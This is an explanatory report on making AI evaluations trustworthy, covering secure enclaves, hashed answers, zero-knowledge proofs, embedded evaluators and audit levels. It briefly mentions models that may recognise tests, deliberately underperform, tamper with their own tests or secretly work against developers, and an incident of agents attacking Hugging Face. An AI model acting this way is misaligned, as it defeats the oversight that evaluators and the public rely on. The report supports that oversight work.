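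Developers can sign contracts and promise not to keep logs, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have no way to verify such a promise. An honest developer can also break it by accident, for example if an engineer saves some requests while fixing a slow server and another team later collects the files for training. The evaluator would probably never find out, because a higher score the following year could also be due to real progress. According to Trask and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found strong evidence in 2024 that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined.

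Knowing how a test works can be enough to game it. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to detect the US emissions test from steering wheel position, speed and other signs, and to pollute more at other times. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer wouldn't need such a program, because it runs the servers and usually knows when a test is happening.

### The August 2026 pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses the term to mean that the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, provided a program called PySyft to coordinate the two sides.

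AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff judged the answers. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

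Flash-Lite, the model tested in the pilot, was a small, inexpensive model from 2025 that ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), so "frontier-class" is a generous description. But its weights and the prompts were secret, unlike the materials in a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe that earlier trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, a very old public model, and the institute contributed five rows of a public biology dataset. The OpenMined announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial gave useful feedback but didn't achieve the main goal, since neither side had anything confidential at stake.

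The technical report on the Google pilot omits the scores for both evaluations, the number of prompts, and the financial cost. Outsiders therefore learned something about the method but not how safe Flash-Lite is.

### What happens inside the enclave

The pilot ran in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer designed so that the machine's operator can't read its contents. The chip manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the machine and read the enclave's memory would find only scrambled data.

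The evaluator also needs to know what the enclave is doing with its questions. The chip provides an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes its hash, the kind of fingerprint described in the previous section. The evaluator compares these fingerprints with the ones it expects. It sends a fresh random number with its request so that nobody can answer with an old attestation from when the machine was running different software. The attestation also includes a new encryption key that the evaluator can use to send questions only this enclave can read.

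A matching fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who builds the program from it gets the same file, bit for bit. A single honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different fingerprint can then expose a substitution.

In the design that Trask and colleagues propose, a double-blind test goes like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. They may exchange mock versions of the model and the questions so that each can write code that works with the other's.
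2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special privileges.
3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it.
4. Each side uploads its code and its secret material over an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it or refuses. Either side may black out parts of its code.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test.
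7. The enclave sends the results to whichever side they agreed on, or to both, and shuts down.

The code blacked out in step 5 could include a line that copies the questions and sends them to the developer. This can be ruled out without revealing the code, because even a secret program consists of ordinary operations. A company may not want to reveal how its model combines millions of multiplications, but it has no need to hide that the model multiplies. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator still can't tell what the hidden code computes, but it knows that the code can't pass the questions on to anyone.

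### How much did the pilot depend on Google?

The pilot fell short of this design in three ways, all of which the technical report discloses. First, Gemini's software uses Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the tool couldn't check it against the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. The model communicated with the other software through a channel that works only within one machine, which is a sensible precaution, but AVERI couldn't be sure there was no other channel without reading all the code.

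Second, outsiders can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints and has had the build process validated externally, so this is probably the least worrying gap.

The third, more serious, is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud operator could read a customer's data only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer. In this pilot, Google operated the cloud, vouched for the machine, and was also the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. A dishonest Google could presumably have vouched for the wrong software without help from Intel or Nvidia, which made the chips.

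Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts," which is a little too strong, because Google could have seen them, though only by cheating deliberately. The setup is still an improvement on a contract, because most of the worry about leaks is about accidents, and an ordinary logging system can't save prompts that never reach it in readable form. Google also had very little to gain from stealing prompts for testing Flash-Lite. The weakness would matter more in a test whose result could delay the launch of a major product.

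The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation, but neither Anthropic nor the UK institute had real secrets to protect at the time. A developer may be reluctant to put its best model on a competitor's machines, even encrypted ones. Using a neutral cloud would remove much of this problem.

### What the evaluator still has to trust

Even on a neutral cloud, the evaluator has to trust the hardware. If a chip's secret numbers leak, someone else can forge its signatures. Researchers have extracted information from earlier enclaves, for example by inducing faults in the chip or by observing side effects such as how long an operation takes. The risk may grow with the size of the model, because a very large model needs many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about its design.

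The approved code may also contain a bug that neither side noticed. An attestation wouldn't reveal it, because it shows only that the enclave is running the program both sides approved. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with models that try to tamper with their own tests, because any change to the software would alter its fingerprint and stop the machine. But the system they describe takes fingerprints as the software loads, so a change made while the program is running wouldn't necessarily show up unless something kept checking.

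An enclave also does not establish that the developer brought the right model. Google supplied the weights for the pilot, and the technical report describes no check that they matched those behind the Flash-Lite that customers use. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, say that enclaves let auditors know they are testing the correct weights. That is true only if the auditors have something to compare them with. For example, the developer could publish a fingerprint of its commercial model's weights, and the enclave could confirm that the tested weights match it. To show that customers get those weights too, the developer would have to serve the model from enclaves that attest to the same fingerprint.

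A fingerprint of the weights wouldn't cover the classifiers and system prompt around them, which can completely change a safety result. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would have the same fingerprint. For its result to describe the product, an attested test would have to include the classifiers and system prompt too.

### Mostly a cost in people's time

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their method at less than 5%. They take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and report no measurement of their own. More recent figures for ordinary use are in the same range. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells enclave services, describe experiments by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Running on eight GPUs, the model was 6.7% slower inside an enclave than outside.

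With the same interpretability tools attached, GLM-5.1 ran 33.4% slower inside the enclave than outside it. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, while the GPU runs at almost full speed. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations needed for each token and replays them with a single instruction, so little has to cross the encrypted link. The tools copy out the model's internal activity at every layer, which they can't do during a replay, so each operation has to cross the link separately.

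The tools slow such tests more than the enclave does. In another set of timings, the same job took 0.445 seconds in normal use, 1.567 seconds with the tools, and 2.168 seconds with the tools in an enclave. The tools made the job take about 3.5 times as long, and the enclave then added 38%. Both slowdowns would probably shrink if someone redesigned the tools to keep the recording for the layers they aren't monitoring.

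The human work is a bigger obstacle. In the 2024 trial, preparing, approving and running a tiny test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. They waited for the computers for only 71 seconds of that time. The files were public, so nobody had secrets to protect. With real secrets, lawyers must negotiate an agreement and engineers must review unfamiliar code, which Trask and colleagues call the main bottleneck. That work also explains why a developer might agree to one double-blind test a year but not to one for every new checkpoint.

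### A secret test can also be a bad test

Keeping a test's questions secret protects them from contamination but doesn't make them good. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate means only that the benchmark found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts differ from what real users would type. The results also vary considerably with the choice of prompts.

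Secrecy can make a bad test harder to fix. Epoch AI and OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because anyone could read them. If the benchmark had been private, only its owner could have found them, and might not have wanted to look. A developer who scores badly on a secret test can't point to the faulty question, and readers can't tell whether the developer's complaint is justified.

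Keeping test details secret from the developer can also make the testing less effective. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early test of one of its models by ARC, now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realized that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can share most of that knowledge in advance without seeing the questions, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. This seems right for a fixed list of questions, but it's less convincing for open-ended testing, where the evaluator decides what to try next and often doesn't know what it needs to ask.

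A partial solution is to keep the questions private but publish everything else about the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answer key, from its design, which includes what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Their main model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST similarly tests face recognition software on secret images and publishes reports.

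By contrast, Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, runs private leaderboards for language models and reveals less about their design. Truong and colleagues worry that the data it sells may resemble the tests, which would give its customers an advantage. At the other extreme, Stanford publishes nearly all of its HELM benchmark, so anyone can check it and any developer can train a model on it.

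Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about the scoring rule. They first list it as content, which they want to keep private, but their conclusion calls for public scoring methods. Publishing the rule seems better in most cases. A different rule can change a score by several points on the same answers, as Anthropic's revised grading instructions for GPT-5 showed, and outsiders should be able to see that.

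Unlike a student taking the SAT, who forgets most of the questions, a company that receives benchmark questions through its API could store every word. A private benchmark with a public design therefore still needs an enclave, a trustworthy developer, or a steady supply of new questions. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each only what it needs to know. That would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to agree on whom to trust.

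### Publishing the questions but hashing the answers

For some tests, hiding the answers matters more than hiding the questions. A public exam on biological weapons would help terrorists if it came with an answer key. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with only hashes of the correct answers. A developer can then run the test on its own computers, without sharing weights or sending anything through an API, and hash the model's answers to see which ones match.

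Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. They then answer each other's questions and hash those answers too, and an auditor keeps only the questions for which enough hashes match. This lets the auditor discard badly written questions without reading the answers.

Hashes can't show that an answer is nearly right, so every answer has to be short and exact, like the standard name of a chemical. The answer also has to be hard to guess. The secret random value that prevents guessing in a hash commitment can't be used here, because the test taker must be able to compute the same hash. Bricman instead hashes each answer together with its question, so attackers can't reuse one list of precomputed hashes for the whole exam. Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute on one processor core.

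Suppose the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals. Trying them all would take a week on one core, but ten minutes on a thousand cores. A language model could speed this up by putting the most likely names first. If the answer were among its top 50 guesses, a single core would find it in less than an hour. Bricman acknowledges this weakness. The aim is to make guessing more trouble than other ways of getting the information.

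Hashed answers do little to verify a company's claim, because the developer of a closed model runs the test and reports the score itself, and outsiders still have to trust that score. The method also can't detect a model that can answer correctly but deliberately doesn't, which is a serious limitation in a test of dangerous knowledge.

### Proving that a model earned its score

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to take the developer's word for a score. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the benchmark, and generates a proof that weights with this fingerprint produced these answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes such a system, which uses a type of short zero-knowledge proof called a zkSNARK. Customers could later ask for a proof that the model answering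 them has the same fingerprint, which would settle the question the Google pilot left open. The system does reveal the model's general architecture.

These proofs protect the model but not the test questions, which the developer needs to run the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that proposals of this kind assume the developer can see the whole test. The proofs offer better evidence about the model than the other methods do, but they protect the questions least.

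| Method | Who can see the questions? | What a good result establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind enclave | The evaluator | The approved code ran on the weights that the developer supplied | Legal agreements and code review |
| Private questions, public design | The evaluator, and the developer if the test uses its API | The model did well on a test whose purpose and validity outsiders can judge | Validity studies and new questions |
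| Hashed answers | Everyone | Someone who can run the model can check its answers without an answer key | Only short, exact answers work |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The evaluator and the developer | Weights with a known fingerprint produced the score | A great deal of computing |

Companies don't already publish such proofs mainly because producing them takes so much computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, an old model with 7 billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the overhead of such methods at thousands of times the computation needed to run the model.

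Proving times have fallen quickly since then. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM needs 30.2, while Sable needs between 0.48 and 0.75, and the researchers tested it on a model with 32 billion parameters. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. Another new system, FlashProve, does hide them and needs 0.56 picoseconds on a much larger model, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. That makes it about 54 times faster than zkLLM. If zkLLM was thousands of times slower than running the model, FlashProve may be around a hundred times slower, or somewhat more, since newer GPUs also run the model faster.

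Proving the results of a short test may already be practical. Suppose a leading model uses 100 billion parameters per token. At FlashProve's speed, each token would take 0.056 seconds to prove. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about 16 hours on one GPU, if the speed stayed the same at that size and the model fit in memory. Neither is certain, because the largest models have trillions of parameters and need many GPUs.

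Proofs for long tasks are much further from being practical. FlashProve's figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens, where relating each token to the earlier ones is a small part of the work. An agent that works for hours may have to handle hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, and that part then takes far more computation. A proof of the model's calculations also doesn't cover the harness, so confirming an agent's score would require separate evidence that its tools and test environment worked as described.

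Checking random samples takes less computation. The developer commits to a record of every step in the calculation, and the checker asks to see a few steps chosen at random. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12.44 milliseconds, again with Llama-2-7B. One check may miss a false calculation, but repeated checks make detection more likely. If each had only a 1% chance of catching a false calculation, 500 independent checks would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. However, each check reveals a small part of the weights, so a developer that wants to keep them secret has to limit the number of checks.

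## How independent are the outside evaluators?

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs can protect secrets during a test, but someone still has to choose the test, interpret the results and decide what to publish. For most safety claims, the public relies on third-party evaluators, bodies outside the developer that test its models or practices. An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, it may refuse a company's money but still need the company's permission to publish.

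### Who does the testing, and who pays

Governments fund some evaluators. The UK's AISI produced some of the best outside evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, but it gets early or unrestricted access only if a company agrees. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Semafor gives no reason for the refusal, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published one. The decision raised fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review the most capable models.

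Anthropic still agreed to some outside scrutiny. On the day of Semafor's report, it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Although the refusal doesn't suggest that the model was dangerous, it makes companies harder to compare. AISI could test OpenAI's Astra with its cyber safeguards off, but without Anthropic's help, it can test only Anthropic's public models with their safeguards on.

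The US government's evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. This may be ordinary coordination, but any White House has political reasons to care which AI companies do well. Outsiders also have difficulty judging the arrangement because the administration has declined to publish its framework for AI security.

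Private evaluators have different arrangements with the companies they test. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic does pay the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). With pooled funding, several companies pay into a common fund and somebody else hires the evaluator, so the evaluator is less likely to lose its next contract over a harsh report.

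AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes rules for such arrangements. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under these rules, an evaluator shouldn't belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so whether it meets the second condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

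### The offer to let evaluators in

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, a model used inside the company can do harm long before its release. Apollo's example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught it. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of a model. Third, a model may recognize that it is being tested.

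In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies. They would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control," but the company could redact material for security, legal or proprietary reasons. This offered much more than early access to a finished model. But much of what happens inside an AI company is proprietary, so its value depended on how Anthropic would use that exception.

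Other companies quickly made similar promises. The open letter cites supportive statements from Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. On September 22, OpenAI published principles that promised evaluators editorial independence. It also planned to let outside groups test models during training. Companies including Anthropic also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These commitments are voluntary.

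### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, 2026). The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

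Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its work. Evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, however, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts. (Reuters also saw a contract, but secondhand accounts of what it allows contradict each other.)

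Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people on either side of a negotiation may want to influence it through the press. But Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of the story. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control," even if it applies only to new evaluators. Inexperienced evaluators will make mistakes, so it's reasonable for the company to see a draft. It could point out errors and leave the final decision to the evaluator, roughly as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

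The fear of leaks is also reasonable. An evaluator who knows how one company trains its models could save a competitor months of work. But another person told Reuters that an evaluator may need the same information to judge a model's risk.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access." *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, among others.

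### What evaluators saw, and what readers saw

METR took part in three evaluations in 2026 that show how much the terms can vary. Details of the OpenAI investigation come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), and details of the pilot come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| Evaluation | Access | Effect on the published report |
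|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February and March | Each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning | METR says no redaction mattered to its conclusions, apart from those it notes |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published in August | Six days on site and more than 1,000 logs from agents | OpenAI could remove non-public information; its comments led the evaluators to change the report's emphasis and tone |
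| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks, about 15 staff interviews and internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the last of these, METR tried to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

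METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny, this estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

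A reader with only these numbers can't tell whether the pace of progress has barely increased or nearly tripled. The redacted evidence might have narrowed the range, though METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgment, but they at least know this because the agreement didn't hide the redactions.

The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the speedup below a factor of 2. The private version, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of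 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public version wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out most of the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that deep access can be worth having even when the company redacts a lot. However, METR didn't publish its verdict on the July models until November 5, 16 weeks later.

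### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

The most obvious worry is capture, meaning that evaluators come to serve the company they are supposed to check. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that loses access can evaluate very little. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may also start to adopt the staff's views.

METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticize a vendor and keep working with it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and the framing of a survey that Anthropic had cited. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But METR is well known and took no fee for its November assessment. People would notice if Anthropic dropped METR after a harsh report, but they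 might not notice if it quietly declined to renew a small consulting firm's contract. The open letter therefore asks for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that evaluators are biased against the industry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who consider advanced AI a major danger to humanity. Evaluators' prior beliefs can affect which risks they study and how they read ambiguous evidence, though these beliefs don't show that their measurements are wrong. Hiring several evaluators with different views would help with both worries, especially if they publish their disagreements, as the letter recommends.

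Evaluators may also see only documents, which a company can prepare more easily than it can prepare every engineer for follow-up questions. The letter therefore asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and direct communication with the company's board. METR's 15 or so interviews at Anthropic partly meet this request. The proposal to have employees watch evaluators at work could make interviews less candid if the observers sat in, since an engineer may be less willing to describe a safety problem in front of a colleague.

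The letter would allow companies to redact information to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, but only where "critical interests" are at stake and only by a deadline. Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment is much broader. Companies and evaluators could still disagree about what counts as a critical interest, because Anthropic would probably say that information useful to competitors does.

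The changes to the OpenAI report raise a subtler problem, because readers can't compare the drafts to tell whether the new tone was fairer or just more favorable to the company. A company's comments can make a report clearer and more accurate, and METR and Redwood Research said that no relevant information was missing apart from the cuts they identified. Publishing the company's comments, with any secrets removed, would let readers judge the change in tone.

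An evaluator may spend months inside a company and still produce a report that doesn't help anyone decide whether a claim is true, a concern summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sensibly proposes building each evaluation around a specific safety claim that the evaluator then tries to verify or refute. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators in a company may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

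Suppose a company claims that its monitoring software covers every internal use of its models. An evaluator could check 300 randomly chosen sessions. If the software had covered all 300, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of sessions. That is much more informative than reporting that the company has a monitoring policy and its staff seem to take it seriously.

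The choice of which claims to check also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people." Apollo's principles, for example, deal with models that secretly work against their developers, and a good result there wouldn't show whether a chatbot is safe for a depressed teenager.

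### Do companies act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to answer this question. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

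Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

The study found no company response to 86% of the problems, but the share that companies actually ignored is probably lower, perhaps much lower. If an evaluator reports a new jailbreak and the company trains its next model to resist it without mentioning the report, the study would count this as no response. Companies may also have good reasons to say little about security fixes, and they fix some problems before an evaluator publishes. Nobody outside the companies can say how much lower the true share is.

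Governments didn't do much better. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

Stephen Casper, the first researcher listed on the study, also signed the open letter and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he has publicly favored stronger outside oversight. The study's main recommendation, that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and following up, still seems right. The researchers based it on a comparison of AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. In US transportation, for example, crash investigators send safety recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation, who must reply in writing within 90 days. A similar rule would place very little burden on AI companies, which could still reject a finding but would have to give their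 reasons.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit provides. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The peak of current practice |
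| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How the company as a whole handles its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The same, across its systems and processes, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence not to need the company's good faith | The company hasn't deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

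Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of leading models. They call it the peak of current practice because most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When companies allow deeper access, they usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and can strongly influence its timing, scope and publication.

The monitoring example helps explain why the higher levels are difficult. An auditor who picks 300 sessions at random needs a complete list of sessions. At the lowest level, the auditor might accept the company's list. A more skeptical auditor could compare the list with records of computer use, but the company supplies those too. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to know that no model ran on unrecorded machines, which could mean accounting for all of the company's AI chips.

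Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and call for research and early pilots. The technical obstacle is easy to believe, since even Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot could not confirm that the tested weights were the ones customers use. The organizational obstacles are that few auditors are qualified and that a company would have to give them access to nearly everything. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that do such evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit if audits became more common. But they also admit that nobody, including their own organizations, can yet provide AAL-3 or AAL-4.

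METR's assessment at Anthropic falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR read a private report, analyzed internal data and interviewed staff, which is the kind of access AAL-2 calls for. It also looked at the company's research as a whole instead of a single product. But AAL-2 requires a broader assessment of the company's risks, and METR studied only one question. Its staff spent about 28 person-weeks on the work and relied on Anthropic's own figures for benchmarks, computing and headcount.

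The levels describe the auditor's confidence, and a reader of a heavily redacted report has good reason to be less confident. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may see only a summary or redacted version, but they want the board, executives and sometimes regulators to receive the full report.

They also want audit conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a company may replace the audited model within weeks.

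### Should outsiders run every launch test?

A simpler idea is to stop companies from publishing their own benchmark scores and have third parties run all the tests. Supporters can point to Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program. It tests competing cars by the same published procedures and gives each a star rating, so buyers don't have to rely on the carmakers' own tests.

In a similar program for AI, a single tester could use the same harness for every model, record the exact checkpoint and publish unflattering results. This would help most with agents, whose scores depend heavily on the harness, and much less with simple question-and-answer tests, where companies' published scores have mostly held up.

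The comparison with cars has limits. A car usually stays on sale for years, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within about three months. Even a car designed to do well in a crash test will usually protect people in similar crashes, because it has to protect the dummy, whereas a model that has memorized a benchmark's answers may be no better at anything else. There are also too few testers to run dozens of benchmarks for every launch, particularly ones in which an agent works for days. Requiring companies to wait for the results would delay useful products and might encourage them to report only cheap tests.

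AI evaluation could instead work like financial auditing, where a company prepares its own accounts and an outside auditor checks samples of the records behind them. The AI company would run the benchmarks, and an outsider would rerun a few that the company couldn't predict. Suppose a company publishes 30 scores and has inflated three of them. An outsider who reruns five at random has a 43% chance of picking at least one inflated score. Over four such launches, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures assume that a rerun would expose the inflation, which requires the same checkpoint and the full setup. Sampling still seems like a much better use of scarce testers than rerunning everything.

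Financial audit also shows what can go wrong when a company pays its own auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and Congress responded by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

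Somebody would also have to write the standards that auditors apply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Such a body could settle technical questions quickly, since the companies know the most about how their models work. But if they also controlled its budget and membership, they would be writing the rules for their own audits.

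## What do laws and regulators require?

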